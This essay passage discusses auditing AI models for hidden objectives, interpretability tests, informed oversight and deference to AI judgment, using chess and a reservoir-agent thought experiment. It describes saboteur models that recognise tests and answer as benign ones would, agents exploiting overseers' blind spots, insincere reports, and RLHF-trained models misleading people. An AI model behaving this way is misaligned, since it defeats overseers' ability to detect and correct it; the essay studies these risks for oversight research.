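In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. Sampling user messages means having the target write the user's next message, and prefilling means writing the first words of the target's answer. None of these tools helped until a second language model generated many varied prompts for the agent. Without the second model, the agent never called the text-completion tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

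Some tools made matters worse. Honesty steering changes the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The conversation summaries came from Petri, a program that holds probing conversations with a model. One target became steadily more peppy as a conversation went on. The summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents applied a familiar concept and called it sycophancy. In this test, the record of the planted behaviour revealed the error.

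Looking inside the models helped in some cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into features that people can often label, it succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 with assisted text completion, which doesn't involve looking inside the model.

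Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model optimises for. They may be right in principle, but the interpretability tools in AuditBench did not yet perform as well as the best prompting methods. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simple alternatives and to judge the methods by the decisions they make possible. They cite the AlphaZero study as a case in which researchers carried out the proposed action and showed that it worked, but that action was teaching chess. Nobody has shown that the same lessons improve decisions about oversight.

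An overseer also needs to know when nothing is wrong. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a benign model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human researcher had two hours to examine the results.

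He classified all five correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do about 3% of the time. He put the probability of being a saboteur at over 97% for each actual saboteur and under 50% for each benign model, and he would have tried hard to block the saboteurs' broad deployment. Working alone, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts.

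This audit bears most directly on claim 4. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to Anthropic, so someone who had learned to predict them from that work could have been badly wrong about how they would behave at Anthropic. The auditor succeeded because the automated conversations included situations where the models misbehaved.

But Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained these models to hide, so they call them overt saboteurs. In one transcript, a saboteur's written reasoning raised the possibility that a request to release another model was a test, and that refusing might earn it more autonomy for sabotage later. The saboteur then checked for the claimed authorisation, found none, and refused. A benign model might have done the same, and only the written reasoning revealed the saboteur's objective. A system that recognises a separating case as a test can give the answer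 that a well-behaved system would give.

### Predicting with and without an explanation

These audits tested whether an investigator could name what was planted. An overseer also needs to use that knowledge to anticipate what the system will do. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that people can predict its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, measure what an explanation adds to such predictions:

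explanation utility = *P*(correct prediction | with explanation) − *P*(correct prediction | no explanation).

One group of people sees the explanation and another doesn't, and both predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. This resembles Michie's comparison between people who study a machine's theory and people who study only its examples, but here people are scored on predicting the machine's behaviour instead of performing the task.

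Suppose the test has 90 ordinary cases and 10 separating cases, and the explanation is a rationalised substitute. When people are given the explanation, their correct predictions rise from 54 to 81 on the ordinary cases and fall from 6 to 1 on the separating cases.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Explanation utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 60% | 90% | +0.30 |
| Separating cases | 60% | 10% | −0.50 |
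| All cases | 60% | 82% | +0.22 |

This explanation scores well overall, but it has made people much worse at predicting the separating cases. An experimenter who knows the planted objective can write separating cases and report the results on them separately. In Bayesian terms, passing these cases is much stronger evidence than passing ordinary ones.

The formula also depends on who takes the test. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers and opaque to experts in the subject, or the reverse. A grandmaster who cannot interpret a list of network features might still predict the program's moves well after seeing a few well-chosen positions.

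### Changing the concept inside the machine

Researchers can also check for a substitute by changing the system's internal representation of a concept and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the grandmaster study, did this to AlphaZero. They took the network's activations *z* for a position and moved them towards a concept vector *v*:

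*z̃* = (1 − α)*z* + αβ(‖*z*‖ / ‖*v*‖)*v*.

The ratio of lengths rescales *v* to the length of *z*, and α and β control the size of the change. The researchers found that β = 0.01 worked best overall. With α at 0.5, the new activations are half the old ones plus a vector in the direction of *v* that is 1% as long as that half.

The altered network was tested on puzzles sorted by strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, with 100 positions for each theme. If *A* is the number of puzzles the network solves normally and *Ã* the number it solves after the change, the improvement is (*Ã* − *A*)/*A*. Going from 60 puzzles to 66 is therefore an improvement of 0.1. Amplifying a theme's vector could improve the network's play on that theme, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had best distinguished positions with the theme from positions without it.

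This is evidence that AlphaZero uses the concepts and doesn't merely carry information about them. But the experiment tested themes that people had already labelled, not the thirteen concepts the grandmasters studied. It therefore supports the method of finding vectors, and only indirectly supports any particular concept in the lessons.

Barez and colleagues suggest several stricter checks. Necessity is the share of a behaviour that disappears when an experimenter disables the relevant part of the network. If a program provokes the pawn to h6 in 80% of suitable positions, but in only 20% with the concept disabled, the necessity score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If disabling the concept caused this 60-point drop and also changed two unrelated behaviours by 10 and 5 percentage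 points, the specificity would be 60/(60 + 10 + 5) = 0.8. Experimenters should also disable random parts of the same size, in case any damage would stop the program from provoking pawns.

An intervention can test the person as well as the network. Before amplifying a concept, the experimenter could ask a player who claims to have learned it to predict in which positions the program will change its move and what it will play instead. A player who had learned a different concept that happens to give the right moves in ordinary positions would be less likely to predict these changes correctly.

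Even a perfect result would support only claim 2, that the concept the player learned is the one the system uses. It would not establish claim 3, because a system uses concepts of its means as well as its ends. In the game with chests, amplifying the agent's representation of keys might well make it collect more keys, whether it wanted them for their own sake or to open chests. Only the levels with surplus keys distinguished those two aims. Interventions and separating cases therefore test different claims, and an experimenter who wants to know what people have understood about an objective needs both.

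### An experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no study in which experts learn from a system with a planted objective and are then tested where that objective matters. Chess would be a convenient setting for one. Experimenters could train two programs identically except for the reward. Program A would get 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss, while Program B would also get 1 for a draw.

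The two programs would often choose the same move, but they should disagree in a level position where a quiet move leads to a certain draw and a sharp one wins 60% of the time and loses 40%. The sharp move is worth 0.6 to both programs, but the quiet one is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. The experimenters would first have to confirm that the trained programs differ in this way, because a program can learn a different goal from the one its reward expresses.

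Each player would then study one of the two programs, using only positions in which both programs choose the same move. If the lessons showed only the moves, they could be identical for both groups, and even the most talented players could not tell which program they had studied. The lessons would therefore need to include more information. One version could follow the grandmaster study and show players prototypes of their program's concepts and the lines it calculated. Another could let players try positions of their own on the program, as Go professionals and the auditing teams could.

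The experimenters should tell all the players beforehand that their program may not be playing to win, since otherwise the players would have little reason to consider other objectives. Some players should study a second copy of A, trained from a different random start. If they reported that its objective differed from A's, the experimenters would know that players were finding differences that weren't there, much as the benign models could reveal false alarms in the sabotage audit.

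The final test would use new positions, both ordinary and separating, and the players would predict the program's move instead of giving their own. Prediction matters because Schut and colleagues noticed that, after the lesson, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. These answers counted as wrong, though the players may have understood the program and disagreed with it.

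Suppose that players in both groups improve on the ordinary positions. Their predictions on the separating ones could then form several patterns.

| What the players have learned | Group A predicts the quiet move | Group B predicts the quiet move | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own program's objective | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Chess ideas, while assuming that every program plays to win | 10% | 10% | 50% |
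| Chess ideas, with no view about the objective | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The figures are invented, but they show why the experimenters should report the groups separately. Players who project their own aim onto both programs have the same average accuracy as players who guess. The important measure is the difference between the groups' predictions, which is 80 points in the first row and zero in the others.

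A large difference would be good evidence that lessons of this kind can convey an objective. To validate the learnability test itself, the experimenters would also have to check whether the players who gained most on ordinary positions were also the best at predicting the separating ones. If they weren't, the learnability score would be a poor measure of understanding an objective, even if some players had understood it.

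A difference near zero, together with good ordinary scores, would count heavily against the inference from learning to objectives. It would show that experts can learn real concepts from a system and still not know its objective in cases where the objective matters. If players failed the ordinary test but passed the separating one, the learnability test would have missed their understanding, as it would for the engineer who knew what the pear machine selected for but couldn't sort pears. Failure on both would be weak evidence either way, because the lesson might have been bad.

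Perhaps the players would succeed only when they could choose their own positions. If so, the practical advice would be to let overseers question a system rather than have them study examples that someone else selected.

The experiment could use strong amateurs instead of world champions. With 20 players in each group and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in players' individual rates, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 8 points, so a true difference of 20 points would usually be detectable.

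### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

An objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this worry about their own models. They planted each behaviour with a short, narrow course of further training, and Minder and colleagues had found that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. An objective that formed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network, and it would leave no invented documents for an auditor to find.

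AuditBench provides some evidence that the way an objective is planted affects how easily it can be found. The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, succeeding in 51.3% of audits on average across the tools. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, and there no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Assisted text completion was especially effective on the models trained on documents, probably because they can be led to write more such documents. A success rate measured on planted objectives therefore can't be assumed to hold for natural ones.

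But planting an objective doesn't make every part of the task easier. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny their quirks, which most developers don't do. An accidental objective might be diffuse but openly displayed. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more, and the answer may vary from system to system.

The worry also applies less to failed tests than to successful ones. If planted objectives are the easy cases, a method that misses them will probably miss the harder ones too. If players couldn't tell program A from program B after a lesson, an overseer would have little reason to trust the same kind of lesson on a system whose objective no one had chosen.

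Anthropic also used its agents on real models, where they found notable behaviours that nobody had planted. This shows that the methods can work outside the games. But without a complete list of the notable behaviours in those models, no one can say what share the agents missed.

Experimenters could get closer to natural objectives by not planting one. They could train a system with a reward that fits several goals, as the researchers did with the coin at the end of the level, and let training determine which goal it learned. They could then identify that goal by testing the system on many cases where the possible goals call for different actions, and keep the result from the players. This standard would be less certain than a record of a planted objective, because a later test could always show that the goal was something else. But it would be independent of the players' lessons, and the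 objective would have arisen in the way that worries an overseer.

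## Overseeing an agent whose stated preferences look baffling

An overseer of a working system usually has no record of a planted objective. Suppose an AI agent has managed a town's reservoir well for six years. One March it says it prefers plan A to plan B. Plan A would let out a third of the water and leave the west sluice open until autumn, while plan B would keep the reservoir full for the summer. The engineers, the council and the farmers downstream all think B is obviously better, and they can't make sense of the reasons the agent gives when they ask.

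### Five explanations of one preference

The agent may know something the engineers don't. It may have inferred from tiny changes in seepage that the dam won't hold at full summer levels, and the engineers would choose A too if they knew. Or the agent may be describing something people already care about, but using a concept they don't have. It might rank plans by a quantity that depends on the soil, the banks and the timing of the flow. Engineers have no word for this quantity, but once translated, it might turn out to be most of what people mean by a healthy river.

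The agent may also value something else. If training rewarded it for a quiet control room, it might want the water low because a full reservoir sets off more alarms. Or its report may be mistaken, and it may say A but would carry out B if it controlled the sluices. Models can be wrong about their own workings, as Claude was about how it adds, and an agent that reported only its next reward could seem to hate finishing a task it always finishes. The report may also be insincere. The agent might not want A, but ask for it because it expects the council to find its next request harder to refuse after refusing this one.

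In a learnability test, the agent shows a group of experts its rankings of a hundred pairs of plans and explains them as well as it can, and the experts then predict its rankings of new pairs. If the agent knows about the seepage, the experts will probably succeed, and failure would suggest that there were too many facts to learn or that the lesson was too short. If the agent uses an unfamiliar quantity, failure is more likely but isn't evidence against the quantity. Experts could easily learn to predict an agent that wants fewer alarms, because the rule is simple, but they would have no reason to share that value. If the agent's report is mistaken, success means that the mistakes follow a pattern, and failure suggests that they don't. An insincere agent can make the experts succeed by telling a consistent story or fail by telling an obscure one.

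The table gives each explanation a prior probability of 20% and an invented chance that the lesson succeeds, then applies Bayes' theorem.

| Explanation | Chance of success | Probability after success | Probability after failure | Evidence that would help separate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows relevant facts | 80% | 27% | 10% | The facts check out, and experts then choose A by their own values |
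| It describes a familiar good in unfamiliar terms | 50% | 17% | 25% | A translation that also works outside the lesson |
| It values something else | 80% | 27% | 10% | It still prefers A where A serves nothing people want |
| Its report is mistaken | 30% | 10% | 35% | Its choices differ from its statements, watched or not |
| Its report is insincere | 60% | 20% | 20% | Its choices change when it thinks nobody is checking |

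With these figures, the lesson is moderately good at detecting mistaken reports, because such reports may have no pattern for experts to learn. It gives no evidence about whether the agent is insincere. It also can't distinguish an agent that knows about a weak dam from one that dislikes alarms, which is the distinction the council most needs. Other figures would change the details, but experts can learn to predict a preference whether or not they have any reason to act on it.

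### Move 37 and the October manuscripts

Being baffled is weak evidence that something is wrong. In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed its 37th move on the fifth row from the edge, where traditional Go strategy strongly discouraged playing at that stage. Envisioning's *Move 37* says that professional commentators at first assumed it was a mistake. Google Arts & Culture reports that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. AlphaGo won the game. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until this move convinced him it was creative.

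A win doesn't prove that every move in the game was good. But players can test move 37 by playing out the position many times with it and many times with a conventional move, then comparing the results. They don't have to understand the move first, because both sides agree on what counts as winning.

Mathematics has a stricter standard, which people are now applying to proofs that few of them have read. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem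 in theoretical computer science. It adds that mathematicians have not confirmed the claims and that experts typically take months or years to review a major result.

OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. About 42% of the main results had such a version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

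If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician can be confident that the formal statement is true even if nobody understands why. She still has to check that the statement matches the paper's claim. For example, a slip in a definition might mean that a theorem about every number of a certain kind applies to no numbers at all. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Checking the statement is still much shorter than reading the proof. For ten results that OpenAI released earlier in 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

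Understanding may come much later, or never. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi relays the complaint that there already aren't enough mathematicians to process the existing AI-generated results. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding the major ones. Mathematics could accumulate theorems that everyone accepts but hardly anyone can explain, which would be a loss to the field but wouldn't make the theorems less true.

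A mathematician using Lean can skip the proof as long as she understands the statement. In the reservoir case, the agent claims that A is better than B, and nobody knows what it means by "better". If it means that the dam is less likely to fail, engineers can test the claim. If it means that something matters more than the town's water supply, the engineers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the plan. A council vote may settle what to do, but it doesn't test who was right the way a won game or a checked proof does.

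### Knowing what the agent knows

An overseer could try to avoid the question of what the agent prefers by learning what it knows. Paul Christiano calls a version of this task informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer who wants an agent to produce outputs that score highly on *U*, what she cares about. She rewards each output *y* with her own estimate *B*(*y*). This works if *B*(*y*) is an efficient estimate relative to the agent, which we can write as

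E_agent[*U*(*y*) − *B*(*y*)] = 0 for every *y* it might produce.

Her estimates may be wrong, but the agent must not be able to tell in which direction. If it knows that the inspectors never visit the west bank, it can predict that they will overrate any plan that damages only the west bank, and the reward will favour such plans.

The difficulty remains even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. A student can copy a paragraph from an obscure novel in a minute, and a much better-read teacher may never find the source, because the teacher sees only the paragraph and not how the student produced it.

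In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer with no such blind spots. The overseer is a question-answering system, perhaps a large team of people with AI assistants, and its beliefs are the answers it gives. The agent is a computation *C*, and its beliefs include any that a reasonable method of interpretation would attribute to it, whether or not it states them. For example, if we assume a chess program is trying to win, we could infer from its move that it believes a certain line is good for Black.

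Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² the agent's and 𝔼 our own. The overseer dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

An overseer dominates an agent if, once we know what each of them believes, we still go by the overseer. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of the dam failing under plan B at 2%, and the agent, on the best reading of its internals, puts it at 30%. If hearing both figures would raise our own estimate above 2%, we think the agent has noticed something the overseer missed, and the overseer doesn't dominate it. Christiano calls a family of overseers "ascription universal" if, for every computation *C*, the member matched to *C* dominates it. He hopes for overseers only slightly more powerful than the computations they oversee.

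Requiring the overseer to dominate the agent is far stricter than a learnability test. A grandmaster could learn one of AlphaZero's concepts perfectly and still not dominate AlphaZero, because anyone who heard both evaluations of a new position would usually trust AlphaZero's. The overseer also can't dismiss a rule of thumb just because it is opaque. If a search through simple programs finds one that labels thousands of photographs correctly, we expect its conclusions about the next photograph to be accurate, so a universal overseer has to know whatever those conclusions imply.

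Universality is also a weaker requirement because the overseer doesn't need to understand why the agent prefers what it does. If she knows everything the agent knows about the consequences of A and B, including the seepage and the alarms, she can choose between them by her own values. An insincere report would do much less harm, since she would not depend on it.

Christiano presents the definition as preliminary and doubts that any of the practical schemes he lists would meet it without further ideas. Whether a scheme meets it also depends on whose perspective is used. He says a debate he judged might be universal from his perspective, but one judged by Alice would not be unless he believed she knew everything he knew. The engineers and the farmers could therefore disagree about whether anyone can oversee the agent.

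### Deciding before anyone understands

The council has to choose a plan this spring, long before it could have such an overseer. It could refuse any plan that nobody can explain, but that policy would have blocked move 37, and it would leave the town with a full reservoir behind a weak dam. Christiano and colleagues also worry that if searching for incomprehensible plans turns out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to do it despite the risk. If so, one cautious overseer couldn't remove the danger by abstaining.

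Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates the harm refusal can do with imaginary memoirs by people who serve ants. In one, the people may only inform the ants. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, the people may act, but only in ways that ants recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse. The gap between people and an AI might be much smaller than the gap between ants and people, but the stories show that a rule protecting the overseer from bad plans she doesn't understand will also rule out some good ones.

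A rule with fewer drawbacks is to approve only steps that the town can reverse. The council could let out 5% of the water, which the April rain would replace, and watch what happens. Some plans can't be divided this way, because the first steps do harm and only the last one brings benefits. The council also has to judge which steps are reversible, and it may be wrong in just the cases where the agent knows more. Opening the west sluice for a week could look harmless but let an invasive mussel into the lower river. A series of small steps can also change who has the power to refuse the next one. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* warns that autonomous AIs with broad goals would have incentives to influence human decisions, and that creating them may have irreversible effects.

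The council could also ask for predictions that it can check. The agent might say that if the water stays above a certain level until May, seepage at the third gauge will double. Someone other than the agent should read the gauge. If the prediction comes true and the engineers had expected no change, they have good reason to believe that the agent knows something about the dam. But the town can carry out only one of the plans, so it will never be able to check most of the agent's predictions about the other. Accurate predictions also don't show that the agent's aims are good, because an agent that wants fewer alarms can predict seepage just as well.

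Deferring to the agent because of its record is the quickest policy, and the only one that gets the full benefit of what the agent knows. Suppose it has carried out 200 plans without a serious failure. If each had the same independent chance of failing, we could say with 95% confidence that this chance is below about 1.5%, because

0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That bound applies to plan A only if A resembles the other 200 plans, and a plan that baffles everyone probably doesn't. An agent that was waiting for an opportunity would also have a perfect record until the opportunity came. The earlier plans succeeded by the council's standards, so their success doesn't show how far to trust the agent when it proposes a different standard.

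For the reservoir, the council would do best to combine small releases with predictions about the gauge, and to ask the agent narrow questions. As with the diamond in the vault, it needs a trustworthy answer to "Will the dam hold?" much more than it needs the agent's whole view of the river, but how to get such an answer is still an unsolved problem.

### Deferring to a better moral judge

Suppose the engineers find that the dam is sound and the agent's choices match its words. The agent prefers A because A would spare several million eels from dying slowly in warm, stagnant water, and it thinks this matters more than the crops and lawns the town would lose. The engineers now understand the preference, but they still can't see why anyone would put the eels first. The agent might be wrong, or it might be a better moral judge than they are.

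The case for deferring to it goes roughly as follows.

1. People's moral beliefs can be badly wrong, and a better judge's view may then look absurd to them.
2. The agent is more likely than the council to be right about this question.
3. If someone else is more likely to be right, we will probably do better by following her judgement than our own.
4. The council should therefore choose A.

The first premise has plenty of support. In 1750 many respectable merchants could not see what was wrong with slavery. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, add a general reason for doubt. If you learned that someone had slipped you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia, you should stop trusting that belief, even though it might be true. Some philosophers argue that natural selection gave us our values in much the same way, by a process that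 doesn't track moral truth. Dale and Saad don't endorse every such argument, but they think the arguments may affect which values we should give to AI. They describe the option of giving an AI system an indirect target, such as whatever the true moral theory endorses, and letting it do the ethical theorising.

The second premise is much harder to support. Sarah McGrath pointed out in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that we can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but have no similarly independent way to check a moral judge. Counting how often the agent agrees with us can't show that its judgment is better than ours. Consistency, wide knowledge and a lack of self-interest might be signs of good judgment, but a judge with all three can still start from a terrible premise.

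An AI might also reason its way to worse values. Dale and Saad imagine a system that correctly learns to discount prejudices that come from tribal instincts. It could then discard everything else that comes from those instincts, perhaps including the belief that friends and family matter. Each step would look like the kind of moral progress its designers hoped for.

Conitzer thinks much depends on whether moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligent AI is more likely than we are to discover them, though it would still have to care about them. If there aren't, it has no such advantage, and we should be less comfortable leaving matters to it. He also asks whether we would accept the verdict if letting humanity gradually die out in favour of a society of lizards turned out to be right. Some people would say that a judge who concluded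 this had shown it wasn't a good judge.

Even a reliable judge might not give us the understanding we want. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes a woman who gives up meat only because a friend tells her that eating it is wrong. She may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to her children or work out what to think about leather. A town that deferred about the eels would likewise be unable to answer the next question and would have to defer again.

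The stakes matter as well. Suppose that choosing A is worth 10 if the agent is right and −100 if it is wrong, compared with 0 for B. Then A is the better choice only if

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 0,

which requires the probability *p* that the agent is right to be above about 91%. It isn't enough for the agent to be a slightly better judge than the council. If the council could reverse the decision, the possible loss would be smaller and so would the required confidence.

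The council can take the agent's view seriously without obeying it. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over a decision. The interests of eels might get a few seats, enough to justify a small release in the hottest weeks. This gives the town time to find out whether the agent's reasons persuade anyone who has thought about them for a while.

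### When the lesson persuades

The remaining policy is to let the agent teach people before they decide. This is the most attractive policy in principle, because people would still make the decision and would have better information. But the teaching can also change what they want, and the agent has an interest in the result.

An agent rewarded for good explanations can still have an interest in giving vague ones. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers a proposal to reward an agent for the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation would lower the overseer's evaluation. Suppose a vague account of plan A scores 9 for approval and 2 for information, while a full account scores 3 and 6. The agent then gets a total reward of 11 for the vague account and only 9 for the full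 one.

There is evidence that training on approval has this kind of effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, using hard reading questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models became better at convincing people their answers were right, but not at getting them right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

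Models can persuade people of false things as well as true ones. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid humans could persuade quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, to choose particular answers. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for right answers, which raised quiz takers' scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

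*Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), by Costello and colleagues, reports the most worrying result for a teaching policy. People discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for or against it. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. People also rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy, so their ratings were no sign that what it taught them was true. However, a later corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to create them.

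These experiments studied short conversations between ordinary people and older models. Engineers who have studied dams for thirty years may be harder to mislead about dams, but their expertise gives them no such advantage in judging how much eels matter. A long course of lessons also gives a teacher far more opportunities to mislead them than a single conversation does.

An ordinary learnability test would not reveal the problem, because an engineer the agent has misled about the river may predict the agent's rankings as well as one it has informed, and may be more enthusiastic about them. So the agent's reward for teaching should depend on what the experts can predict about the world, in cases chosen by someone other than the agent, and never on whether they approve of A.

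The overseers can also measure persuasion directly by having a second teacher prepare an equally skilful lesson in favour of B and assigning the experts to the two lessons at random. If 80% of the experts who hear the case for A come to prefer A, and 75% of those who hear the case for B come to prefer B, their agreement mostly reflects which teacher they had. If most of both groups end up preferring A, the preference holds up even against a skilful case for B. The second teacher shouldn't be a copy of the agent, because a copy might share its aims and argue badly for B on purpose. The farmers downstream would be a better choice because they already want B, and a different AI system could help them prepare the lesson.
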